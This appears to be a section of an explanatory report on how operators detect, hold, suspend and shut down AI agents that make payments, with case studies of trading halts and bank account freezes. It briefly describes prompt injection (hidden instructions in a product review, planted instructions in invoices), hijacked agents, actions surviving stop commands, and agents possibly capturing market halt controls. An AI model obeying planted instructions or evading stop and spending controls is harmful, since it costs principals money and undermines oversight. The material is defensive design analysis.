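A monitoring system can respond to a flagged transaction with anything from a log entry to a halt of the whole market. Stronger responses prevent more losses but also interrupt more legitimate business. Once an x402 payment has settled, the system can only limit further payments and try to recover the money.

### From a log entry to a market halt

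| Response | What it prevents | What it breaks | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the payment | nothing yet, but the record helps later checks | nothing | nothing to undo, though the payment itself may be final |
| Ask the principal to confirm | a purchase the principal doesn't want | work that can't wait for an answer | yes, unless the offer expires |
| Delay the payment | a loss that a slower check would catch | urgent purchases | yes, unless the offer expires |
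| Cut the agent's limit or rate | large or rapid further losses | large or urgent orders | yes |
| Refuse the payment | this loss | the purchase and any steps that depend on it | the agent can try again if the offer is still open |
| Suspend the agent | its further payments | all its other work | yes, apart from missed deadlines |
| Stop related agents | losses through helpers or accomplices | the work of innocent agents | yes, but restarting takes longer |
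| Halt the market | losses that spread from agent to agent | everyone's trade | trading can resume, but half-finished deals may have failed |

A mistaken hold on the $38 registry report usually delays the firm by a few minutes, while a mistaken approval can cost it $38 if settlement is final. This difference favours early, mild responses.

Refusing a transaction can also harm the user. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, imagine an agent that pays a holding deposit on a rented flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID, and the user's security monitor correctly ends the process. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and the application is left unfinished. A person could have negotiated or decided to accept the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to offer the user that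 choice before it aborts, though they acknowledge that the user may be asleep or offline.

### Allow, restrict or block

A system with two thresholds allows payments with low scores, restricts those in the middle and blocks those with high scores. Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.8. The agent's usual $4 report scores 0.1 and goes through. The $38 report from a new seller scores 0.5, so the system holds it. An order for $45 of gift cards scores 0.9, so the system refuses it and logs the attempt.

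Besides asking for confirmation, Yu, Guo and colleagues suggest switching off an agent's most powerful tools or sending the case through a stricter audit. For example, the system could stop a purchasing agent from paying new sellers for the next hour, but still let it buy its usual $4 reports while someone looks into the $38 one.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a control layer that can also "sanitize" an action, which means altering it before letting it through, for example by reducing a number to a permitted maximum. This is riskier for purchases than for most actions. If the system cuts an order for ten reports to two, the agent may notice that eight are missing and order them again. Refusing the order and telling the agent the limit would be safer.

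Transactions with the same score needn't get the same response. Bhatia and Neuman argue that thresholds should depend mainly on how reversible an action is, because this determines whether a mistake has any remedy. An operator might hold final payments that score 0.3 or more, but hold payments into escrow only if they score at least 0.5. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly sorts actions in advance by whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for those that can't be compensated for. For an agent that pays by ordinary x402, these would include nearly every purchase, so the rule would need to exempt small amounts.

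### When the evidence is missing

Sometimes a check can't run, for instance because the database of past payments is offline. A system that fails open lets the payment through, and one that fails closed refuses it. Failing open keeps the business running but gives an attacker a reason to disable the database. Failing closed removes that reason, but a technical fault could then block every agent's payments at once.

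The right response depends on why the history is missing. A new agent has no history, so the peer averages and low spending cap described earlier suit it better than a refusal. If the history exists but the system can't read it, stricter treatment makes sense. For example, the system could allow payments of up to $5 to sellers on a locally stored list, with a total limit of $20 until the database is working again. The firm can then lose at most $20 during the fault, and its agent can still buy a few reports.

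A system can also fail open unintentionally. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in popular frameworks for building agents. In one of them, CrewAI, developers can add a check that runs before each tool call, but if the check crashes with certain kinds of error, the call goes ahead anyway. A spending rule in such a check could stop working without anyone noticing.

Microsoft's Entra can have a similar gap. According to Microsoft, a compromised agent can keep its access indefinitely after Entra flags it as risky, unless an administrator has set a policy that blocks risky agents.

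### Suspending an agent, step by step

Suppose the firm's agent has spent $120 of its $400 monthly limit when it begins paying a new seller $38 every thirty seconds. After the fifth payment, the monitoring system suspends the agent.

AWS recommends saving a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then revoking its credentials, and then alerting the workflows that depend on it. Taking the snapshot first makes sense because a shutdown could destroy this evidence. But an agent that pays $38 every thirty seconds could spend another $152 during a two-minute snapshot, so a payment system should stop signing new payments before taking one.

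AWS revokes a flagged agent's permissions by attaching a deny-all policy to its identity. AWS warns that if only the software is stopped, the agent could restart with the same identity and permissions. It keeps the identity for investigators to examine. If a thief copies the private key to an ordinary crypto wallet, the operator can't revoke the key, because the blockchain accepts any payment with a valid signature. The operator has to move the remaining money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

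**The system should account for payments already sent.** Suppose the agent had also signed two more $38 payments, but the connection dropped before the replies arrived. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking the agent's credentials doesn't cancel a request that another company's service has already received. An error message doesn't prove that a payment failed either, because the action may succeed even if the reply gets lost. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that this is a long-standing problem with remote requests.

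The system should therefore record the two payments as "unknown" and ask the seller or the payment service what happened. Until it finds out, it should count the $76 as spent. The agent then has $14 left of its monthly limit instead of $90, so it can't buy the same reports again. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, similarly blocks automatic retries after an unknown outcome until there is enough evidence of what happened. With x402, if the blockchain shows no transfer by the time the signed authorisation expires, the seller can no longer collect the money.

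Even a stop command within the agent's own software may not stop every action. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested six agent frameworks, and in every one, at least one kind of action could still take effect after someone had cancelled it.

**The system can stop tasks that the agent delegated.** The suspended agent may have asked other agents to buy things on its behalf. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends that a shutdown signal pass from each agent to its sub-agents. It also suggests giving sub-agents a fixed lifespan, so that any that miss the signal still stop eventually.

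The signal may not be enough once a task has reached another company. According to *Airlock*, A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, lets an operator cancel tasks one at a time but doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task waiting in another company's queue, with goods already reserved. Even after the operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's software exit, the queued task can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

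Zhu and Wang propose adding a "fence" to every service that could complete such a purchase, so that the service rejects any action that depends on the withdrawn authority. In a small simulation without real providers, services accepted a late action in three runs without fences and rejected it in two runs with them. The method requires every service involved to cooperate. If one can neither block pending work nor report on it, the system labels the shutdown "indeterminate" and never treats a timeout as success.

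Stopping every agent in the chain can go too far. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent uses one helper to compare prices and another to read invoices, and the accounts department also uses the invoice reader. *VERA* (2026) proposes stopping only the agents that lose all their authority:

agents to stop = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}).

*G* is a map of who has delegated authority to whom, and *e* is the delegation that the firm withdraws. "Reach" means all agents that receive authority through an unbroken chain, and the backslash means "except". Here, the purchasing agent and the price helper stop. The invoice reader keeps working for the accounts department, but Zhu and Wang add that it must drop any tasks it was doing under the withdrawn authority.

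**The system can notify the principal.** Bhatia and Neuman recommend a short summary of what the agent completed, what the system undid, what is still pending and what is irreversible. The firm's summary might read: "Five payments of $38 went through and can't be reversed. Two more are uncertain. The agent can't make new payments." For a bookkeeper who has to act quickly, this is more useful than a full log, which mainly helps investigators later.

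If the bookkeeper finds that a colleague really did need seven foreign reports, the agent can return to work. AWS recommends requiring more than one person to authorise this, so that nobody restores the agent too early. The operator first needs to find out whether the two unknown payments went through. If the agent restarts the task, it may word or split its requests differently, and the duplicate check may not recognise them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* contrasts this with ordinary software, which normally repeats the same request with the same identifier. The operator should therefore give the agent a list of completed payments instead of asking it to redo the task from memory.

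Stopping an agent should also withdraw all its open approval requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, warns that if a request stays on the screen after a stop, a late click on "Allow" can still run the step. The guide also describes a stop that closes a request but sends the model a false message that someone denied it and that the model shouldn't retry. An agent that received this message might abandon a purchase the firm wanted.

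### Controls that operators can use today

AWS's guidance aims to isolate an agent within minutes of detection, and it advises testing the whole procedure every quarter. Minutes are fast by the standards of a security team but slow for an agent that pays several times a minute. A spending limit helps because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting a problem. The most that the firm can lose before a suspension takes effect is

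maximum loss = the smaller of (remaining limit) and (payments per minute × amount × minutes).

If a hijacked agent makes ten $4 payments a minute and suspending it takes five minutes, $200 is lost. If only $60 of the agent's daily limit remains, the loss stops at $60, but that limit would also block a legitimate $80 order and does little against a thief who takes $2 a day.

The wallet or another system outside the agent has to enforce the limit, because a manipulated agent might ignore its own instructions. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype that works this way. In one example, it limits an application to $1 of running costs and its coordinating agent to 25 tool calls and three sub-agents. These limits cover computing rather than purchases, but a wallet could use the same design. Sub-agents need to share their parent's spending limit, because each new one would otherwise increase the total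 they could spend.

Luo and Leon-Garcia ran three example applications 50 times each, with deliberate faults in half of the runs. A script stood in for the human reviewer and approved every request, so the runs show that the prototype can pause an agent but not that a reviewer would catch a bad action.

When an administrator confirms in Microsoft's Entra that an agent is compromised, Entra automatically sets the agent's risk level to "high", which triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents. The administrator can also disable the agent, which prevents it from signing in to Entra and connected applications. For a wider problem, Microsoft describes a policy that stops broad categories of agents across an organisation, including agents created later, from obtaining access tokens. Microsoft advises running such policies in report-only mode first, to see what they would block.

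Disabling an Entra account doesn't stop an agent from spending if the agent pays with its own wallet key without signing in to Entra.

### Repair after the payment

If a payment has already gone through, the simplest remedy is a refund. One refund may not be enough for a purchase with several steps. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method called sagas, which pairs each step with a compensating action that offsets it. If a later step fails, the system carries out the compensating actions for the completed steps.

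Suppose an agent books a $500 trade-fair stand and orders $200 of printing, and the monitoring system then refuses its $40 courier payment because the courier is fraudulent. If the firm no longer has time to find another courier, the system cancels the printing and then the stand. The printer keeps $50 and the organiser keeps $100, so the firm recovers $550 of its $700. Compensation is often only partial, as it is here, and finding another courier would have been better if there had been time.

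Compensating actions, such as refunds, are harder to automate for agents because agents don't always follow a fixed plan. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to work out the details of each compensating action, since the model may invent them. RAC instead uses a log of what the agent did. For a refund, the log would supply the original payment reference and amount, so the model wouldn't need to generate them.

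When an agent passes work to another company's agent, the second agent may not know how to undo it. Bhatia and Neuman propose putting the compensating action in the digital permission that authorises the work. A permission to book a stand would then include the instruction for cancelling the booking. They say none of the main permission formats does this now. There also seems to be little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a mechanism for reversing changes in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

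If the system quietly reverses mistakes, developers may also become careless and let agents act on weaker evidence to avoid bothering users with questions. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that every reversal should permanently count against the agent's reputation, even if nobody lost money. They present this risk of carelessness as a hypothesis and have not measured it.

### Leaving time to intervene

Escrow makes repair much easier because the seller doesn't yet have the money. Reid and colleagues also recommend clearance periods, a cooling-off time before a transaction becomes final. In their example, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The negotiations take several days and the agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. With a clearance period, the company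 could still cancel.

A clearance period has to be long enough for the whole response:

clearance period ≥ time to detect + time to decide + time to cancel.

If the alarm takes ten minutes, the decision three hours and the cancellation five minutes, the clearance period must be at least three and a quarter hours. But if the alarm sounds at 5 p.m. and nobody looks at it until 9 a.m., the decision alone takes at least 16 hours. Sellers aren't paid until the clearance period ends, so a seller with $1,000 of sales a day and a two-day period always has about $2,000 outstanding.

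Clearance periods work best for goods the seller hasn't shipped yet. A registry report arrives within a second, so a dishonest buyer could copy it and then cancel. The seller could withhold the report until the payment clears, but then the agent would lose the speed that made x402 attractive. A reasonable compromise would be to settle small data purchases immediately and apply a clearance period to large orders.

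Clearance periods also need a shared marketplace or payment system that can impose them on both the buyer and the seller. Reid and colleagues propose them for organisations that have agreed to common rules. An agent that buys from an unknown seller on the open internet can't count on a clearance period.

Where settlement is final and nobody holds the money, the firm can ask the seller for a refund, pursue a legal claim or claim on any insurance. It can also block the seller to prevent further losses. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) proposes another source of compensation, a deposit that agents would place in escrow before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. The deposit would cover losses only up to its own size, and it would tie up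 money that honest agents could otherwise use.

### Circuit breakers for a market of agents

Some problems involve too many agents to be solved by suspending one. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many shopping agents all switch to the cheapest supplier. The surge in demand leads that supplier to raise its price, so the agents move to the next one, and the cycle repeats. Each purchase may be within its agent's mandate, and no single agent causes the instability.

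*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tiered circuit breakers within a controlled market separated from the open internet and real financial systems. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in the number of transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources. Responses would range from raising transaction costs or limiting the request rate for particularly fast agents or one part of the market, to pausing all non-essential activity. Trading would fully resume once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

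This is only an outline. Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical limits, don't define "non-essential" and report no trial. The details would matter. A surcharge of $0.01 per transaction, for example, would make a $0.001 data request eleven times as expensive but would hardly affect a $40 order. It could slow a flood of tiny payments but wouldn't deter one large theft, and every honest agent that buys data by the request would have to pay it too.

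Reid and colleagues suggest adding a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. In the supplier example, this would give people and other systems time to react before the agents all switched again. But every urgent purchase would have to wait too, even when the market was calm.

A breaker also needs an operator with enough reach. If a fault spreads through several marketplaces, halting one of them may just move the activity elsewhere. Reid and colleagues say that operators currently have no forum for coordinating such a halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting everyone's business. Concentrating the power to halt trade creates a different danger. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the controls and disable them or use them as a weapon. They call for accountable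 operators but don't explain how to ensure this. (Stock exchanges already have automatic halts, whose record is the best available evidence on how such measures work.)

### Stalled work and provoked suspensions

Suspending an agent can harm the agents that depend on it more than the flagged payment would have. If a factory's purchasing agent stops, its scheduling agent may wait for parts that nobody has ordered. AWS recommends giving each dependent workflow a fallback, which is a safe alternative route for when the agent is unavailable. For example, the factory could send urgent orders to a member of staff. The fallback needs checks at least as strict as those on the normal route. Otherwise, an attacker could trigger a suspension to push payments through the weaker checks.

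Someone may also provoke a suspension just to disrupt the firm. A competitor could send the firm's agent invoices containing obvious planted instructions, hoping the monitoring system will suspend the agent for reading them. If the agent didn't act on the instructions, the system can defeat this tactic by blocking the sender and leaving the agent running. Suspending the agent is reasonable if it tried to pay, even though someone else caused the problem.

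Complaints from counterparties need similar caution. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent can register many false identities and use them to praise itself, and it could use the same identities to accuse a rival. Counting complaints by verified owner instead of by agent would make the system harder to manipulate, but this requires reliable records of who owns which agents. The deposits proposed in *Distributional AGI Safety* would add a financial motive for false accusations, because the supposed victim might receive the money.

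Ending each suspension automatically after a set time would limit the damage from a false or deliberately triggered alarm, but a thief who still controlled the agent could wait for the suspension to end. The operator could reduce this risk by giving the agent new credentials and, until a person has reviewed the case, setting a low spending limit and allowing payments only to its established sellers.

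## What have automatic halts and account freezes done in finance?

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts since the American crash of 1987, and banks freeze accounts that their software flags as suspicious. Regulators have investigated several failures of these controls minute by minute. In some cases the controls stopped a mistake too late, and in others they cut off large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong.

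### Knight Capital: a fault that nothing could stop

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent faulty orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed the events in an order that settled its case against the firm.

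According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault lay in the router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg used to count the shares traded and stop when the order was complete. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the feature. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and on the eighth server that setting still switched it on.

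| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 of these emails before the market opens. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server starts sending orders and never registers that they are complete. Senior staff see large positions building up in one account. |
| Next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the fault while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activates Power Peg there too. |
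| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders. |

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

Knight had evidence of the problem, including emails sent an hour and a half before the opening, but it hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Its monitoring screen displayed positions without the limits that applied to them, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff still noticed the positions at the opening, so the main failure was in suspension. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading.

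The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the router. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. The SEC also faults Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The duplicate rule described earlier is a similar check on an agent's payments.

Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down when they lost too much. It also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks used leftover test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could also send faulty orders.

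### Citigroup: alarms that nobody passed on

Citigroup's London trading arm had many more controls, and they stopped most of a much larger mistake. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two British regulators that fined the bank, gives the sequence in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024):

| Time on 2 May | What happened |
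|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the bank's own automated orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave. |
| 08:54 | The trader types 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. This creates a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, of which 18 are visible without scrolling. The trader overrides all those that the system allows a trader to override. |
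| 08:56:40 | The remaining orders start to trade. Within six seconds, the system sends the monitoring desk 284 alerts about their size. |
| 09:07 | The trader looks at a separate risk screen and sees that the bank has sold far too much. |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the orders. |
| 09:31 | A risk team emails the monitoring desk. It gets no reply and follows up four hours later. |

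Hard blocks, which a trader can't override, removed $248 billion of the orders before they reached the trading system. Another $7 billion failed because of missing data and closed markets. Once the rest began to trade, four automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders, worth $163 billion. The algorithm was also spreading its sales over the day, which left more time to stop them. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was only 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had intended. A broad European index fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

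The hard blocks let so much through because they limited each order to $2 billion but set no limit on the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on baskets since 2013, and the FCA concludes that the same control in London would have cancelled the entire basket. A softer warning did cover baskets of more than $100 million, but a data feed was down that morning, so the warning showed only that the total couldn't be found. The trader could dismiss it like the others, so the control failed open.

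The same missing data also made the trader's own check fail. Without a price for the index, the software used −1 as a default and displayed the value of the basket as −58,000,000. The trader, who expected to see 58 million, continued. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

The covering desk, which normally watched clients' orders rather than the bank's own, then failed to escalate the size alerts or the suspensions. While the market fell, its staff phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the other regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), adds that the risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader eventually found the mistake before either of the teams responsible for monitoring did.

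The bank had also weakened one of its automatic controls, which suspended trading in a share once the price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020 the bank raised this limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. The control suspended only eight orders on the day of the incident. Within two weeks the bank had returned the limit to 5%, cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit on baskets.

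An earlier incident at the same firm shows that a block can itself cause a loss. In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its size limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it and resubmitted 2 million shares in time for the closing auction. They saw the rejected sale only after the auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. According to the PRA, the monitoring software didn't link related orders or rank its alerts by size, so staff went through them one by one.

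### Bank of America: a freeze with no investigation

Traders' mistakes cost their employers money, but when a bank wrongly freezes an account, most of the harm falls on the customer, at least at first. During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards for 12 American states. In the summer of 2020, many more cardholders began reporting transactions they hadn't made. Until then, to check such a report, the bank might compare the transaction's location with the cardholder's home, look at cash machine footage or contact the cardholder.

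On 28 September 2020 the bank replaced these steps with an automated filter that looked for three indicators. If a claim matched any of them, the bank decided that there had been no unauthorised transaction, denied the claim and generally froze the account, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022). So a person who reported a theft could lose access to the money still in the account.

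The bank denied about 188,000 claims in this way, without further investigation. It also ran the filter over old cases and took back refunds on more than 11,000 claims it had already investigated and paid. People with frozen accounts went without their benefits for weeks, and in some cases months. Some missed bills, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

The bank didn't review the flagged accounts individually. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that finding real fraud would require a detailed look at specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB doesn't say how many frauds the filter stopped, so nobody can calculate the filter's precision from the order. Even high precision wouldn't have excused the way the bank treated the people it had flagged wrongly.

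Those people had no workable way to appeal. In California the bank generally told them to prove their identity to the state's employment agency, which had answered and resolved 1% of incoming calls in August 2020. The bank hadn't told the agency about the filter before introducing it. In its first notices, the bank told customers that it had denied their claims but not that it had frozen their accounts. Callers to the bank's claims line waited more than an hour on average that autumn.

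In March 2021 the bank replaced freezes with blocks, which also stopped all transactions but which cardholders could lift by verifying their identity. It kept denying claims based solely on an automated filter until June. The CFPB's order in *Bank of America, N.A* forbids the bank to deny a claim or freeze one of these accounts solely because of an automated filter. The bank had to compensate its customers and pay $225 million in fines, $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reports that the OCC ended its own order against the bank in June 2026.

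### Wells Fargo: the whole account instead of one deposit

From at least 2011 to October 2016, when Wells Fargo suspected that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank, the freezes affected more than a million customers. They lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it. Wells Fargo agreed to pay them more than $160 million, or very roughly $160 each.

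It is less clear what review was missing here. In its public statement, the CFPB blames the freezes on a "faulty automated filter", but in its order it describes a system that picked out suspicious accounts for employees to review. If employees did review these cases, they didn't prevent the harm. In the order, the CFPB objects to the bank freezing more money than necessary. For example, if someone with $3,000 in an account pays in a suspicious cheque for $500, the bank can hold the $500 and leave the $3,000 alone. Wells Fargo now has to use such a hold, or another measure short of a full freeze, when that is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. It may still block an account completely when the risk justifies it.

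Both banks settled without admitting or denying the findings. Wells Fargo's order ended in January 2025, according to Wells Fargo (2025).

### The flash crash and the five-second pause

The best case for a market-wide halt comes from 6 May 2010, when American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% in minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The main investigation is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the futures and stock-market regulators.

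The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. A fund manager's algorithm was set to sell 75,000 of these contracts and sold about 35,000, worth $1.9 billion, in the 13 minutes before 2:45 p.m. Among long-term investors, sellers sold a net 80,000 contracts in that time and buyers bought only 50,000. Investigators quoted by Mother Jones (2010) say that an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 to prevent a cascade of further falls. They say that some of the pressure to sell eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

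FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on stopping the original seller. That makes it plausible that the pause helped by giving buyers time to respond. But this is one event, and prices might have turned at about that moment anyway.

The pause also covered only the futures. Individual shares kept trading, and a separate crisis was starting in them. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few moments earlier. America already had a circuit breaker for the whole stock market, but the indices didn't fall far enough to trigger it, as Benzinga's *SEC Report* confirms.

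Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses. Each firm was sensibly protecting itself from prices it didn't trust, yet the pauses probably made things worse. One firm that stops trading does little harm, but the CFTC and SEC warn that a market can run out of buyers if many firms withdraw together.

From June 2010, the exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% or more in the previous five minutes. The SEC first applied this rule to the companies in the S&P 500, then extended it that September to about a thousand large companies and some funds. However, a single trade at an absurd price could trigger a pause, which came too late to prevent that trade.

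Price bands later replaced single-stock circuit breakers. Nobody can trade a share outside a band around its average price over the past five minutes. If that average is $40 and the band is 5%, the share can't trade below $38 or above $42. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands therefore prevent most bad trades, and a brief disturbance can pass without a pause. The change made pauses rarer for the large-company tier of shares and more frequent for the rest.

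### China's circuit breaker and the rush to sell

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and suspended it on 8 January. All trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, and lost more than 10% in four trading days.

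Critics blamed the "magnet effect", the idea that an approaching halt speeds up the fall that triggers it. Suppose the index is down 6%. An investor who might want to sell later in the day knows that a further fall of one percentage point will make that impossible, so they sell now, and their sale brings the halt closer. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares have the most reason to hurry, because they can't limit their losses while the market is closed. China's design left only two percentage points between its limits, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had little time to act before the second.

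The most detailed evidence supports the critics. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations of trading in individual shares around the four halts. Prices tended to fall further as the market approached a limit, especially the second. They allowed for two other explanations: the separate price limits on individual shares and the tendency of a falling market to keep falling. Risky and thinly traded shares were affected most.

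*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result from theory. In its mathematical model of a market, prices become much more volatile as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely, and the paper's data fit the model's predictions. The rush before a halt may also push some prices up. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a few shares that rose to their daily maximum during the collapse. By one measure, the pull towards that maximum became six times as strong when the index came within three points of a market-wide halt.

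*Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect between China's two limits and concludes that the limits weren't easy to reach. This contradicts Xiang and Lu, who found the effect was strongest there. Xiang and Lu's evidence is finer-grained and addresses the obvious alternative explanations, so it deserves more weight. Still, all of these Chinese results come from four halts on two days, and more detail about those days can't show how the market would have behaved without the breaker.

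There is less doubt that the breaker failed at its main task. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Kim, Suardi and Zhao, finds that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility instead of stabilising the market. A halt can help when prices have fallen by accident, as in 2010, because buyers return once they have had time to assess the fall. But investors with a lasting reason to sell will still want to sell after a 15-minute halt. In an MIT Sloan article, Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, raises the same doubt about later American halts, asking whether the market needed to pause so often during a major shock to the economy.

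### What carries over to agents

The lesson from Knight that applies most directly to AI agents is that a limit has to be able to stop payments. If a firm's dashboard turns red when its agent passes $400 for the month but the wallet keeps signing payments, the firm has the same problem Knight had. The limit also has to cover total spending, because an agent's payments can be split to get past a per-payment limit. Citigroup's basket passed partly for the same reason, since the hard blocks applied to each order separately.

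When someone loosens a limit for an unusual week, the change should have an end date. If the firm raises its agent's limit from $50 to $150 while it prepares for a trade fair and nobody lowers it afterwards, a hijacked agent can take three times as much with each payment.

The two banks' experience supports holding a doubtful payment before suspending the agent, and suspending one agent before freezing a wallet that several agents share. It also supports checking, before switching on a new filter, that the people who must clear its mistakes know about it and can handle the work. But while holding a suspicious deposit contains most of the risk, an attacker who controls an agent can try another payment after one is held. A wider suspension is therefore easier to justify when the evidence points to the agent and not just to one purchase.

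The magnet effect is more of a concern for agents that trade than for agents that shop. An approaching halt gives the firm's agent no reason to buy a registry report early, but it might give agents competing for scarce goods a reason to rush. If they knew that a marketplace would pause at 10,000 orders an hour, they could hurry to order at 9,000 and cause the pause. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the possibility is a reason for caution about the circuit breakers that researchers have proposed for agent markets, particularly any with two limits close together.

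A short pause also works differently in a market than in a payment wallet. During those five seconds in 2010, other traders could compare the price with what they thought shares were worth and come back to buy. Delaying a $38 wallet payment for five seconds helps only if the system runs another check in that time. Five seconds is long enough for a language model to read the agent's instructions, but not for the bookkeeper to look at the case. Price bands may be easier to copy, with the seller's public price list as the reference.

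An exchange's authority is the hardest thing to reproduce for agent payments. Every order on an exchange must pass through its system, so the exchange can stop them all at once, and it knows which member sent each one. In 2010 the exchanges could also cancel trades after they were made. An ordinary x402 payment can't be cancelled afterwards, and if one marketplace halts, an agent can pay a seller somewhere else. Exchanges had a smaller version of this problem when futures trading paused while shares kept trading.

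Regulators can also assign blame more easily when they know who the participants are. A rule already required brokers to have working limits in place before they sent orders to the market, and every faulty order on 1 August 2012 came from a firm that the SEC could name and penalise. On a public blockchain, the owner of a wallet address may not be identifiable.

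## Who can see, stop and answer for an agent's payment?

Up to six parties take part in an agent's card purchase: the principal, the platform that runs the agent, the wallet that holds the payment credentials, the merchant, the payment network and the bank. Each can stop the payment at some point, but none has all the evidence needed to judge it. Payment law is mostly written for payments made by people, so it is often unclear who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistaken payment.

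### Six partial views of one purchase

Suppose a firm tells its agent to buy a printer from an established retailer for less than $300. Hidden instructions in a product review send the agent to a fraudulent shop, which charges the firm's card $280. The times below are approximate.

| Party | What it sees | What it can stop | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | its own instruction and, later, the bill | the agent's authority; it can also dispute the charge | minutes to weeks |
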